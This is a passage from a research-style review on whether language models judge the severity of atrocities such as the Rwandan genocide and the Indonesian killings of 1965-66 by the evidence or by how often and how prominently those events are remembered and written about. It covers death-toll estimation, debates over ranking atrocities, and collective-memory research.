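# How corpus frequency and commemoration shape language models' judgments of historical harm severity

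## What is being asked, and what severity means

Large language models learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to answer questions. People sometimes ask them about atrocities, such as how bad a massacre was or which of two was worse. Writers, schools and governments have produced a great deal of text about some atrocities and very little about others that killed similar numbers of people. A model trained on that text might rate the much-discussed atrocities as more severe, either because the evidence supports the rating or because those atrocities appear more often in the text. Readers can rarely tell which from the answer alone.

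Between April and July 1994, Rwanda's army, police, militias and many ordinary Hutu citizens killed most of the country's Tutsi minority, around half a million people or more. In Indonesia, from October 1965, the army and its civilian allies killed real and suspected members of the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) and its affiliates. Eickhoff, van Klinken and Robinson (2017), in *1965 Today*, put the dead at about half a million, with perhaps another million people detained without trial. The death tolls are of the same order, but the Rwandan genocide is much better known. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, calls it "indelibly etched into the conscience of humanity". Robinson (2017), in *Down to the Very Roots*, describes the Indonesian killings as "largely neglected in the broader literature on genocide". Martin Shaw observed on openDemocracy that comparative studies of genocide tend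 to set the Holocaust beside the same few cases, usually including Rwanda.

Suppose someone asks a model which of the two was worse. A careful answer would distinguish the respects in which one could be worse, give the evidence on each with its uncertainty, and perhaps decline an overall verdict. The answer "Rwanda" may be right in several respects, but a model would also give it if its training text held far more about Rwanda and it had no other basis for choosing.

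Either of two training stages could produce such a result. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including its tone, caution and moral language. What the model can state without documents in the prompt is called parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Thin coverage of Indonesia in the corpus might leave the model with few facts about 1965. Post-training might add a graver tone for widely recognised events, even when the model has equally good knowledge of less recognised ones.

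### Severity, documentation, commemoration and corpus frequency

In everyday talk, calling an atrocity "important" conflates four things. Severity is how bad a harm was, judged on stated dimensions such as deaths or intent. Documentation is the amount and quality of evidence about it, including archives, testimony, demographic studies and scholarship. Commemoration is organised public remembrance, such as memorials, museums, official days, school curricula and state recognition. Corpus frequency is how often an event appears, under all its names, in the text a model was trained on. Commemoration and corpus frequency are two measurable sources of salience, which is how readily an event comes to mind or appears in a model's output.

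In Indonesia, official textbooks, museums, monuments and ceremonies generally leave out what the victims of the 1965-66 killings suffered, as Eickhoff and colleagues report, and restrictions on archives have kept reliable documentation scarce. Yet according to Inside Indonesia's *The killings of 1965-66*, the government of General Suharto, who took power through the violence, openly presented the killings as a justified response to a communist threat. A corpus could therefore contain many mentions of 1965 and still contain little about the dead. Counting mentions is also difficult because the events have many names. A search for "Indonesian genocide" would miss most texts about "the communist purge" or "the 30 September Movement", the group of officers whose kidnap and murder of several generals gave the army its pretext.

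Many texts repeating the same estimate can also raise corpus frequency a great deal without adding any documentation. The usual figure of 500,000 Indonesian dead appears throughout the literature, but *New Findings on the Indonesian Killings of 1965–66* (2017) points out that estimates of the toll had rested entirely on anecdotal accounts.

### Worse in what respect

Death toll is the obvious first measure of severity, but the estimates do not securely rank Rwanda and Indonesia. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, estimates that the genocide killed 562,000 to 662,000 Tutsi. For Indonesia, The Jakarta Post (2016) gives a range from 500,000 to as many as 3 million and notes that no official toll exists. The country's National Commission on Human Rights put the toll at 600,000 to 1 million, according to KUNM's *Exposing Indonesia's Cold War Communist Purge* (2012). Rwanda's toll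 is somewhat larger if the lowest estimates are compared, but Indonesia's is larger by hundreds of thousands at the top of the commission's range.

Rwanda and Indonesia are much easier to rank by the share of the group killed. Human Rights Watch concluded that the genocide killed about three quarters of the Tutsi population of Rwanda. The PKI had an estimated 3.5 million members in 1965, and its affiliated organisations had some 20 million more. Half a million dead would be one in seven of the members alone, or about one in fifty of the whole movement. Rwanda's share is far higher either way, although the size of the gap depends on who counts as the group. Cases with very different death tolls can also have similar shares. Kiernan, in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, compared Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge with East Timor under Indonesian occupation. Many more people died in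 Cambodia, but each place lost over a fifth of its population.

McDoom dates the Rwandan genocide from 6 April to 19 July, which is 105 days. Over that period, Verpoorten's lower figure means more than 5,000 deaths a day. Most of the Indonesian killing took place in about six months, so a toll of half a million means fewer than 3,000 deaths a day, while a toll of a million would make the rate about the same as Rwanda's. The pace also varied within Indonesia. Robinson writes that some 80,000 people died in Bali in little more than three months, after two months with almost no killing.

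Intent is harder to put on a scale. *Rwanda*, in the Online Encyclopedia of Mass Violence, classes the killing there as a "total genocide", unlike the partial one in Burundi in 1972. Indonesia's army leaders called for the physical annihilation of the PKI, and Robinson shows that the timing of the massacres varied with the politics of regional commanders. Where a commander resisted, killing began only after he was removed or outside troops arrived. In West Java, the commander chose mass arrest, and relatively few people died. Rwanda ranks higher than Indonesia if intent means a plan to kill every member of a group, but the gap narrows if it means deliberate direction from above.

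The word "genocide" can distort this dimension. The 1948 Genocide Convention protects national, ethnical, racial and religious groups but not political ones, so several scholars have called the Indonesian killings a "politicide" instead. Others disagree. Eickhoff and colleagues cite one political scientist who places the case on the boundary, a historian whose broader definition covers it, and the judges of an unofficial people's tribunal in The Hague, who found that the perpetrators had targeted "a national group". A model that treats "genocide" as the most severe category would rank Rwanda above Indonesia partly because the Convention excludes political groups.

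Judging severity by suffering and lasting damage means considering survivors. The translated 2012 statement by Indonesia's commission, Komnas HAM, lists torture, rape and forced disappearance among its findings, along with continuing mental distress among victims' families because of discrimination. More than a million people passed through detention camps, some for ten years or more, and Inside Indonesia reports restrictions that affected even children not yet born in 1965. Torture and rape also accompanied the Rwandan killings, and there is no common unit for adding up such harms. Rwanda's wider damage includes later deaths in refugee camps and in neighbouring Congo. Verpoorten estimates that 542,000 Hutu died during the 1990s from violence, disease and war conditions combined, a figure she calls a "guestimate". Some of them died in a civil war that began before the genocide. Whether their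 deaths count as part of "Rwanda 1994" depends on where the event is taken to start and end, and that choice alone can change a severity rating substantially.

International criminal law offers one standard for weighing such dimensions. Article 17(1)(d) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires the court to turn away any case that lacks "sufficient gravity". The treaty does not define gravity. A comment in ICC Forum's *The Gravity Question* attributes the omission to an "understandable reluctance to rank or quantify extreme human suffering". The court's prosecutors have since named the factors they consider, which another ICC Forum contributor lists as the scale, nature, manner of commission and impact of the crimes. Scale covers the number of victims, and nature covers the kind of crime. Manner of commission can include planning and cruelty,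 and impact includes effects on survivors and communities. The share of a group killed is not a separate factor, though it could fall under scale or impact.

The standard has limits as a way to compare severity. Prosecutors use it to decide whether a case clears a threshold, which is easier than ranking two cases that both clear it by a wide margin. It also assigns no weights to its four factors. A model could defensibly rank Rwanda and Indonesia on each factor and still have to decide how much each one counts towards an overall verdict. Fame could influence that decision even if the model made no factual error.

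### Why death tolls are ranges

Even the death toll, the most countable dimension of severity, rests on estimates. The most direct method is to count the dead, as Rwanda's government did in a nationwide census of victims in July 2000, six years after the genocide. It reported 1,074,017 dead, 93.67 per cent of them Tutsi, but McDoom notes that only 934,218 of those entries had answers to every question on the form. Counts at single sites can be less reliable. Human Rights Watch found that estimates for one place often differed by a factor of ten, perhaps because untrained observers had made most of them. Estimates for the parish of Rukara ranged from 500 to 5,000.

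Demographic subtraction works from the living. The researcher takes the group's population before the killing, projects it forward as if nothing had happened, and subtracts the survivors:

deaths = population before × (1 + growth rate)^years − survivors

Verpoorten's calculation shows how much the estimated death toll depends on its inputs. The 1991 census recorded 597,459 Tutsi, or 8.42 per cent of Rwandan nationals. Growth of 2.5 per cent a year would bring that to about 643,000 by July 1994, and subtracting 150,000 survivors leaves 493,000 dead. But many Tutsi had reason to register as Hutu, and the government had reason to undercount them. Local officials, who knew the families, had recorded a Tutsi share of 10.63 per cent in 1987. Verpoorten applies that share to the 1991 population, which raises the 1991 figure to 754,713 and the 1994 projection to about 812,000. Subtracting the same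 150,000 survivors gives 662,000 dead, so correcting the baseline adds 169,000 to the toll.

The survivor count is just as open to dispute. The figure of 150,000 comes from head counts in camps in July 1994, plus allowances for people elsewhere. Later surveys found between 202,000 and 309,368 survivors, but by then a support fund gave people an incentive to register as survivors, and some Tutsi had returned from abroad. Verpoorten settles on 150,000 to 250,000 survivors, which gives her range of 562,000 to 662,000 deaths.

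McDoom, using similar methods, estimates that 491,000 to 522,000 Tutsi died. The government's census implies just over a million deaths in the same group, about twice as many. That figure also exceeds Verpoorten's reconstruction of the entire Tutsi population, 812,000, though she regards this as a minimum. The disagreement is politically charged. McDoom argues that the numbers and identities of victims determine who counts as the victim group, and that this status brings sympathy, support and some protection from criticism. He therefore wants researchers to state the time and place each estimate covers, publish their data and explain why they trust it. He also warns against averaging rival sources, because doing so rewards the most biased ones.

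Gaddy and Gargiulo's *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?* tested a common version of subtraction, which projects total populations from before and after a crisis using crude growth rates. They found that it often misses by large, unpredictable margins because it needs more precise inputs than are usually available after a crisis. Their criticism applies most directly to Verpoorten's figure for Hutu deaths, which starts from the national censuses of 1991 and 2002 and an admittedly ad hoc guess about migration. Her Tutsi estimate uses separate survivor counts, but it also depends on an assumed growth rate. Census work on Java, in Indonesia, has similar problems because it measures abrupt population change, which New Mandala's *Mapping the 1965-66 killings in Java* cautions mixes deaths with missing births and people moving away.

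A third approach is to ask specialists how wrong the recorded figures are likely to be. For *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) questioned the people who compile the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a register of organised violence since 1989, and fitted probability distributions to their answers. This gives a range of plausible tolls for each recorded number. This method covers only events that some source reported, so it cannot recover a massacre that no source reported. For older cases, published estimates can differ enormously. The same paper cites figures from 75,000 to 2.2 million for the victims of the Khmer Rouge.

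These ranges allow bias that no fact-check would catch, because every number used can be a published one. Rwanda appears twice as deadly if someone compares the Rwandan government's count with half a million for Indonesia, but Indonesia appears nearly twice as deadly if they compare McDoom's estimate with the Indonesian commission's upper figure. Commemoration may also influence which number people repeat. According to The Society Pages, scholarly works, documentaries, museums and memorials have widely cited a figure of 800,000 for Rwanda. That is higher than either demographic estimate of Tutsi deaths, though Hutu victims may account for part of the difference.

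### Whether anyone should rank atrocities

Some people object to comparing the severity of historical harms at all, so better numbers would not satisfy them. The longest argument on this point concerns the Holocaust, Nazi Germany's murder of six million European Jews. *The Politics of Uniqueness* (1999) describes two camps in the United States. Steven Katz, Deborah Lipstadt and Daniel Goldhagen held that the Holocaust was unique. David Stannard, Ward Churchill and Norman Finkelstein attacked that position as ethnocentric and an implicit denial of other genocides.

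People who call the Holocaust unique usually mean that it differed from other genocides in kind more than in size. *Understanding the holocaust* describes the position that a systematic attempt to eradicate Jewry and its culture was qualitatively different and marks a limit of human understanding. Anyone who believes this has reason to distrust a common severity scale, because even ranking the Holocaust at the top treats it as different only in degree. Some defenders of uniqueness also think comparison minimizes the crime. *The Attacks on the Uniqueness of the Holocaust*, an opinion piece from the BESA Center, quotes the genocide scholar Israel Charny's complaint that some academics describe the Jews as one persecuted minority among several and so erase the fact that the Nazis targeted them as Jews.

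Opponents of uniqueness answer that historians understand events by comparing them, and that comparison takes nothing away from the victims. The argument flared up again in 2020 and 2021 among Dirk Moses, Michael Rothberg, Jürgen Zimmerer, Achille Mbembe and others. One of the questions, according to *The Holocaust “comparability” debate* (2021), is whether German colonialism was connected to the war on the Jews. Looking for a connection requires comparison but no ranking, and many scholars who compare freely would refuse to rank. Jens Meierhenrich, quoted in The Society Pages, deplores a "moral hierarchy of suffering" in which "genocide has become a numbers game". An interviewee in the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *Is it possible to compare the Holocaust to other genocides?* considers comparison to be in bad faith when its purpose is to prove uniqueness. The interviewee also doubts that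 numbers alone explain what sets the Holocaust apart, since Mao's China killed many more people.

Both camps can therefore object to the question "which was worse?", one because it fears a shared scale would make the Holocaust ordinary, and the other because it fears a hierarchy would make other victims matter less. A model's answers should respect these objections, and refusing to rank can be a considered response. The objections are weaker against narrow questions, such as which event killed a larger share of its target group. It also matters whether a model refuses consistently. A model that declines to rank the Holocaust against anything but readily ranks two obscure massacres may be following a moral argument, or it may have learned caution only around famous events.

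### Whether fame is a fair cue

If ranking is sometimes legitimate, fame might be a reasonable guide to it, because large atrocities leave more survivors, more witnesses and more to report. Estimates by Vesco and colleagues also suggest that larger events are recorded more completely. For incidents with a single recorded death, the Uppsala coders thought the likely toll was about double the recorded one. At 100 recorded deaths it was about 30 per cent higher, and above 23,000 the records if anything ran slightly high. Someone who knew only that one event had been written about far more than another would probably do better than chance by guessing that it was the larger. Fame can also create evidence, because commemoration encourages survivors to testify and institutions to keep archives.

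But fame has other causes. Bachleitner (2024), in *Trauma in world politics*, argues that the "global hierarchy of suffering" reflects international recognition rather than the gravity of events. That recognition depends on existing power structures and on whether a victim group has the means to make itself visible. News coverage shows similar distortions. Vesco and colleagues cite research finding that international news reported only 28.5 per cent of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. They also cite a study finding that, during Libya's 2011 revolution, media in non-democracies ignored government atrocities and over-reported those of rebels, while media in democracies did the reverse. An event can also stay obscure because the perpetrators won, as in Indonesia.

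How well fame indicates severity depends on which events are compared. Fame may separate a skirmish from a genocide quite well. But when two events each killed hundreds of thousands of people, size can explain little of the difference in attention, so power, language and politics have to explain most of it. Fame is therefore the weakest guide to severity in the cases where people argue about ranking.

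When a model has no other information, guessing severity from fame is defensible, provided the model presents the answer as a guess. Once it has tolls, population shares and findings about intent, whether from training or from documents in the prompt, fame should add little. If fame still raises an event's severity rating, the model shows popularity bias, the tendency to choose the better-known option regardless of whether it is correct. A model may fairly express less confidence about Indonesia, where the evidence is poorer, but it should not assume a low toll for that reason.

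A clean test would use matched pairs of events that are similar in severity and documentation but differ in commemoration or corpus frequency. No published study appears to have run such a test from end to end. Existing research mostly examines single steps in the process: how societies come to remember some harms, how remembrance becomes training text, what models retain from that text, and how they compare or rate what they have retained. Much of it concerns subjects other than atrocities, so a finding about one step is only indirect evidence of how a model would compare the severity of atrocities in Rwanda and Indonesia.

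## Why some harms are remembered more than others

Two atrocities of similar size can receive very different amounts of public attention, and scholars of collective memory have studied why for a century. Collective memory is what a group, such as a family or a nation, retains and passes on about its past. Theories differ over what keeps an event in public view. Proposed factors include a surviving community, funded institutions, teaching in schools, and a link to another event that is already famous. All of these also give people reasons to keep writing about an event.

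### What keeps a harm in public view

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945) founded the study of collective memory with the claim that people remember as members of groups. Families, churches and nations supply what he called social frameworks, the shared reference points that people use to recall the past. People recall most easily what the groups around them also remember, and they lose a memory when they lose touch with the group that shared it. *The Collective Memory Reader* (Olick, Vinitzky-Seroussi and Levy, 2011) reprints passages from his late work that extend this idea to whole societies. He wrote that a society forgets past events because "the groups keeping these remembrances fade away", not out of ill will or indifference. He also observed that groups give more significance to events that affected them, whereas a historian tries to treat every fact as equally worth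 recording.

On this account, a harm stays in public memory when its survivors and their descendants remain a connected group. A killing that scatters or silences its target group may be forgotten even if it was enormous, so greater severity can reduce remembrance. Rwanda and Indonesia fit this prediction. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi-led rebel movement, won the war in July 1994 and has governed ever since, which gave the victims' group political power. Indonesian survivors lived under Suharto's rule for three decades.

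Halbwachs also held that each generation reconstructs the past to suit its present. The sociologist Barry Schwartz tested that idea on the artworks in the United States Capitol. According to *Collective memory*, he found that the meaning of historical events differed greatly before and after the Civil War. But he concluded that recorded history limits such changes, because later generations can select from the record but cannot rebuild the past at will. Later campaigners can therefore revive the memory of a little-known harm only if someone wrote about it, photographed it or told others.

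The French historian Pierre Nora put more weight on institutions. In *Between Memory and History* (1989), he argued that modern societies have lost the settings, such as peasant communities, in which people once passed on memory through daily life. They build "sites of memory" instead, including museums, archives, cemeteries, monuments and anniversaries. In his view, these sites survive only through "commemorative vigilance", so a harm should stay prominent where someone has the money, legal power and motive to maintain its sites. Nora added that some ethnic minorities had long possessed memories but little or no "historical capital". His evidence comes mainly from France and includes no measurements, but the prediction that harms stay prominent where people can and want to maintain their sites can be checked against particular cases.

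Jan Assmann, an Egyptologist, and Aleida Assmann, a literary scholar, distinguished two kinds of collective memory that last for different lengths of time. Communicative memory lives in everyday conversation and lasts about 80 to 100 years, or three to four generations. Cultural memory is fixed in texts, rites and monuments, and can last for millennia. A harm is therefore most at risk of being forgotten when its last witnesses die, unless people have already preserved its memory in these lasting forms. Aleida Assmann divided cultural memory into a canon, which people actively teach, display and reread, and an archive, which they store but seldom consult. An atrocity that is thoroughly documented but little commemorated is in the archive but not the canon.

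In *Multidirectional Memory* (2009), the literary scholar Michael Rothberg argued that groups borrow from one another's memories and that remembering one atrocity can help people speak about another. He rejected the assumption, made in many arguments about commemoration, that public attention to one group's suffering leaves less for another's. One of his examples is the Black American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who visited the ruins of the Warsaw ghetto in 1949 and later wrote that the experience had changed his understanding of racism. Another is France around 1961, where public testimony about the Holocaust grew alongside protest against state violence in the Algerian War. If Rothberg is right, a famous atrocity can draw attention to lesser-known ones, especially those that people compare with it. His cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

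### What students name as important

Surveys show more systematically which events come to mind. In a 2005 study by the psychologist James Liu and colleagues, World War II came first among student samples in all twelve societies surveyed, six Asian and six Western. Liu, Paez and colleagues repeated the exercise in twelve more countries for *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009), with between 60 and 367 students in most of them. They asked students to imagine teaching a seminar on world history, write down the seven most important events, and rate how negative or positive each one was.

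Students named World War II most often in ten of the twelve new countries. In East Timor, more students named the Iraq War, and in Turkey slightly more named World War I. On average, 48 per cent of the events students named involved war or collective violence, and 72 per cent came from the twentieth or twenty-first century. Students also gave extra weight to their own country's past.

| Students in | Named World War II | Named the September 11 attacks | Named a violent event or famine closer to home |
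|---|---|---|---|
| India | 61% | 49% | Partition of India and Pakistan, 15% |
| Indonesia | 79% | 60% | Bali bombing, 21% |
| East Timor | 39% | 36% | Dili massacre, 19% |
| Ukraine | 100% | 22% | Great Hunger of 1932–33, 47% |
| Spain | 45% | 30% | Spanish Civil War, 23% |

The killings of 1965–66 are missing from the Indonesian top ten, although a fifth of the Jakarta students named the 2002 Bali bombing, which killed 202 people. The earlier killings took nearly 400 times as many lives on Bali alone. The students probably didn't omit them for being national rather than world history, since they should then have omitted the bombing too. In East Timor, the 1991 Dili massacre, which a foreign cameraman filmed, ranked above the Indonesian invasion, which began a far deadlier occupation.

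No country's top ten included the Rwandan genocide. The Holocaust appeared in only one, tied for tenth place with 12 per cent, perhaps because many students counted it as part of World War II. An open question with seven slots shows which events people name without prompting, but it captures only the most salient ones, so it cannot rank atrocities below that level.

Liu and colleagues used very recent events to work out where students' answers came from. The September 11 attacks appeared in nine top tens and the Iraq War in eight, although neither could have reached most school textbooks by then. The researchers credited mass media and word of mouth. But the Asian tsunami of December 2004, which killed over 200,000 people and received enormous coverage, made the top ten only in India and Indonesia, both of which it had struck. Some students may have answered before the tsunami, since data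 collection began in October 2003. Even so, the result suggests that people fit wars and attacks into their idea of world history more readily than natural disasters.

### Importance is not severity

People rank historical events differently when researchers supply a list than when they have to recall the events themselves. In *Social representations of history, wars and politics*, Techio, Bobowik and colleagues asked 1,179 students in Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Portugal, Spain, Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde to rate the importance of 40 events from 1 to 7 and, separately, how negative or positive each was. The Industrial Revolution averaged 6.24 for importance, above World War II at 5.93 and World War I at 5.68. In the open surveys, it had usually ranked well below both wars. Techio and colleagues suggest that people asked to recall events name vivid ones, which the media and textbooks have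 made familiar, but recognise the importance of less vivid events when they see them on a list.

The Industrial Revolution's high importance score also shows that importance differs from severity. An event can be important because it changed how people live, for good or ill. Students judged the Iraq War more negatively than World War II (1.71 against 2.03) but considered it less important (5.06 against 5.94). Asking a language model for the "most important" atrocities would therefore reveal little about how severe it would rate them.

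The closest human data on severity are ratings of how negative or positive people consider historical events. In *Cross-Cultural Dimensions of Meaning in the Evaluation of Events in World History?*, Liu, Paez and colleagues (2012) collected such ratings from 5,800 students in 30 societies, on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Terrorism had the lowest average, 1.68, followed by the atomic bombings at 1.89. The Holocaust averaged 1.96, the tsunami 2.05, the September 11 attacks 2.11 and World War II 2.17.

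Some events with very large death tolls scored much closer to neutral. The Sino-Japanese War of the 1930s, part of a conflict that killed well over ten million Chinese people, averaged 3.07. The Partition of India, which killed at least hundreds of thousands, averaged 3.82. China's Cultural Revolution, a decade of political persecution that many historians estimate killed more than a million people, averaged 4.15, which is slightly positive. The September 11 attacks killed just under 3,000 people, but students rated them almost a point more negatively than the Sino-Japanese War.

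Ignorance could explain much of this, since students who know little about an event may choose a number near the middle. Liu and colleagues note that the Opium War, the Sino-Japanese War and Partition were probably not well known outside the countries involved. Other students may have rated an event's consequences instead of its violence. In the 2009 survey, Chinese students gave the Sino-Japanese War an average of 4.2, which the researchers connected with Japan's eventual defeat. A near-neutral average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that students believed few people suffered.

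The fixed list was also partly selected by fame. Most of its 40 events were included because they had ranked in the top ten in at least two societies in the earlier open surveys. Harms that few students had thought of were not rated, apart from a handful that the researchers added. Techio and colleagues found that students rated European and North American events as more important than others, at 5.36 against 4.25 on average. The gap was widest in Guinea-Bissau, at 4.79 against 3.09. But the list contained almost nothing from African history, and the two groups contained different kinds of events. The Western group included the Renaissance and the Moon landing, while the other was mostly wars and disasters in Asia. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of events rather than a preference for the West.

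### What people want remembered

Surveys that ask which events are important don't show whether people want to keep the memory of those events alive. A common theory holds that nations preserve the history that flatters them and suppress the rest, so perpetrator countries would have little interest in remembering their own crimes. In *Do People Across the World Want to Remember Positive Ingroup Histories?*, Kazarovytska, Árnadóttir and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in the United States, Australia, Germany, Iceland, India, Chile and Kenya. They asked 1,050 people to name important events and compiled a list of 80 for each country. Another 2,045 people then rated five random events each on features such as whether their own group had acted morally and how much power it had held. They also rated how much society should keep each memory alive, for instance in schools and films.

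The theory held in only some countries. In the United States, Iceland, India, Chile and Kenya, people were more willing to remember events in which their group had behaved morally and less willing to remember events they saw as a threat to the group. Australians and Germans showed neither tendency. When their own group had held power, Americans and Australians were more willing to remember immoral conduct. A perpetrator nation's public may therefore support remembering its crimes, particularly where schools and governments already encourage it, as in Germany.

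This evidence covers only harms that have already gained some attention. Kazarovytska and colleagues chose the events that people named most often and discarded ratings from anyone who lacked basic knowledge of an event. Those choices were sensible for studying motives, but an atrocity that a country had successfully kept from public knowledge would not appear in the results.

### How attention departs from death tolls

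News coverage often determines whether people outside a region hear of a harm. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied which of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 American television networks covered. They estimated that, with other features held constant, a disaster in Africa needed roughly 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to have the same chance of coverage, and a food shortage needed nearly 40,000 times as many as a volcanic eruption.

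Eisensee and Strömberg also found that disasters received less coverage, and less American relief, when they coincided with other big stories such as the Olympic Games. This is the kind of competition for limited space that Rothberg disputes. But an evening news programme has a fixed length, whereas historians and campaigners can add books and memorials over decades, so one harm can crowd another out of the week's news and still help people remember the other harm many years later.

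Researchers can use Wikipedia to track attention to an event after news coverage fades. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (Ruth García-Gavilanes, Milena Tsvetkova and Taha Yasseri, 2016) compared articles on aircraft crashes in English and Spanish. Editors' attention to older crashes depended on the airline's home region, and English Wikipedia covered crashes of North American airlines more promptly. Readers' interest faded within about a week, regardless of how many people had died. *The memory remains* (García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) found that a new crash also sent readers to articles about earlier ones. On average, the additional views of these older articles together exceeded the views of the article on the new crash. This supports Rothberg's idea that one memory can revive another, although the pattern is partly due to links between Wikipedia articles.

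West, Leskovec and Potts (2021), in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, fitted a formula to the way attention fades. They tracked 2,362 public figures who died between 2009 and 2014 and counted daily mentions in English-language news and on Twitter. Their model divides the share of documents that mention a person, S, into two parts:

S(t) = a·t^(−b) + c

Here t is the number of days since death. The term a·t^(−b) is a burst of attention that starts at a on the first day and shrinks at a rate set by b. The constant c is a lasting level of attention. In the news, b was 1.34 and the burst fell below the lasting level after 14 days, so on day one it was about 34 times the lasting level (14^1.34 ≈ 34). After 31 days, the burst made up only a quarter of all attention. On Twitter, b was 1.54 and the burst fell below the lasting level after 18 days.

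West and colleagues fitted the curve only to mentions after death, yet the constant c was close to the attention that people had received before they died. On average, then, death greatly increased attention for a few weeks but left long-term fame almost unchanged. Only about 7 per cent of people in the news data belonged to a group with a large and lasting rise in attention. The average curve also shows a small peak on the first anniversary of death, which fits Nora's emphasis on calendars.

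West and colleagues call the burst communicative memory and the constant cultural memory, but they use these terms somewhat differently from the Assmanns. For Jan Assmann, communicative memory lasts for most of a century, while in the fitted curve it gives way to cultural memory within three weeks. The data also stop 400 days after death, so the constant might still decline over decades. *Persistence of collective memory of corporate bankruptcy events discussed on X (Twitter)* cautions that online counts of this kind track public attention, which influences memory but is not the same thing.

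West and colleagues had enough biographical detail on 870 of the people to see who gained most. Other things being equal, an unnatural death multiplied the immediate jump in news coverage by about four, while a background outside the English-speaking world cut it roughly in half. People who were more prominent before death also gained proportionally more. These factors explained less than a fifth of the variation between people. The study concerns celebrities and leaders, and nobody appears to have fitted the same curve to atrocities. If atrocities behave similarly, the intensity of the first reports will be a poor predictor of attention a year later, and the lasting level will depend on the standing the victims and their country already had.

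### Bengal, Ukraine and the Congo

The 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, shows how these influences combine. It struck after wartime inflation and the loss of rice imports from Burma had made food too expensive for the rural poor. An official inquiry in 1945 estimated 1.5 million deaths, and the economist Amartya Sen later estimated about 3 million. British authorities censored reports until August 1943, when the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* published photographs of the starving. Most of the dead were landless labourers, fishermen and others who left few written accounts, and no court tried anyone for the famine.

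Four years later, Partition divided Bengal between India and Pakistan. Neither country made the famine part of its founding story, and in Britain it was an awkward subject beside victory in the war. Bengali artists kept depicting it, from Bijon Bhattacharya's play *Nabanna* (1944) to Satyajit Ray's film *Ashani Sanket* (1973), so someone who reads Bengali may encounter the famine more often than someone who reads only English. The journalist Kavita Puri, who recorded survivors for the BBC series *Three Million* (2024), reported that the victims had no memorial or museum anywhere. Those survivors were in their eighties or older, so the famine is at the end of Jan Assmann's period of living memory. The famine was not in the Indian top ten in the 2009 survey, though those students lived in Mumbai, far from Bengal.

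The Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 killed around four million people, a toll of the same order as Bengal's. The Soviet government denied it for decades, which should have suppressed memory of it at least as much as British censorship did in Bengal's case. But Ukrainian emigrants in North America organised commemorations and collected testimony, and a commission of the US Congress reported on the famine in 1988. After independence in 1991, the Ukrainian state also supported its commemoration. When Liu and colleagues later surveyed Ukrainian students, 47 per cent named the famine, and they rated it 1.1 on the seven-point scale, where 1 is the most negative. In Russia, which had also suffered famine in those years, it did not make the top ten.

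Severity could account for part of the difference in how the two famines are remembered. Many historians hold that Stalin's government deliberately intensified the Ukrainian famine, while accounts of Bengal more often stress neglect and wartime priorities. Both readings have critics. But intent cannot explain why the Ukrainian famine became much more prominent after 1991, because the event itself had not changed. An organised diaspora, a new state, and the opening of archives after the Soviet collapse explain the change better.

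King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. His agents and the companies he licensed used hostage-taking, floggings and killings to force Congolese people to gather rubber. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild estimated that the population fell by about ten million, but the territory had no census at the time, and other historians consider the figure unprovable or too high. It also combines losses from killings, disease, hunger and a lower birth rate, so it is not a death toll like Verpoorten's for Rwanda.

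In the 1900s, the atrocities in the Congo were among the best known in the world. The British campaigner E. D. Morel led a mass movement against Leopold's rule, missionaries showed photographs of mutilated children to audiences in Britain and America, and Mark Twain wrote a pamphlet about it. Interest then collapsed. According to Hochschild, Leopold had his Congo state's records burned in 1908, and Belgian officials long kept other files closed to researchers, including testimony that Africans had given to an inquiry. The reform movement disbanded in 1913, and a year later Germany invaded Belgium, which people in the Allied countries now saw as a victim. The Congolese had no state of their own to commemorate the atrocities until 1960.

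Hochschild's book helped bring the subject back to a wide readership, and he could write it because the campaigners had published so much at the time, which is Schwartz's point about the written record. Much of the surviving account therefore comes from English-speaking reformers, and far less comes from Congolese people in their own words. In June 2020, during worldwide protests against racism that had begun in the United States, Antwerp removed a statue of Leopold, and King Philippe of Belgium expressed his "deepest regrets" for the violence of the colonial past. The protests had renewed attention to another group's history, much as Rothberg would expect.

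### International recognition

States can also raise a harm's standing abroad, and United Nations days of remembrance show the international hierarchy that Bachleitner describes. The General Assembly created one for the Rwandan genocide in 2003 and one for the Holocaust in 2005. In 2024, it added one for Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in July 1995. Germany and Rwanda led the proposal, which passed by 84 votes to 19, with 68 abstentions. The Bengal famine, the atrocities in the Congo Free State and the Indonesian killings have no such day, although each killed many times more people than the Srebrenica massacre.

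Death tolls clearly did not decide which killings received a commemorative day. International courts had ruled that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, which gave supporters of a day for its victims an authoritative finding to cite, and the trials had produced a large public archive of testimony and forensic evidence. The recognition was not arbitrary, because those rulings concern intent, which is part of how severe a harm is. But courts can rule only on cases brought before them. No international criminal court has tried anyone for the Indonesian killings, and a genocide ruling would be difficult because the Genocide Convention excludes political groups. A government proposing a day for the victims of 1965 would have to do so without a record of convictions and probably against Indonesia's wishes.

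## How remembrance becomes training text, and what models learn from it

A day of remembrance produces new text every year. On 7 April, the UN's day for the Rwandan genocide, officials give speeches, newspapers print features and teachers look for lesson plans, and much of this ends up on the web. Indonesia's official day connected with the events of 1965 is Pancasila Sanctity Day, on 1 October. It honours the murdered generals, so text about it contains little on the later victims. School curricula add study guides and exam questions. News outlets publish far more articles per event about some conflicts than about others. Encyclopedia editors then summarise whatever books and reports exist.

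Developers of language models usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, discard much of its text, and add books, Wikipedia and computer code. An event's corpus frequency therefore depends on what developers discard as well as on what people wrote.

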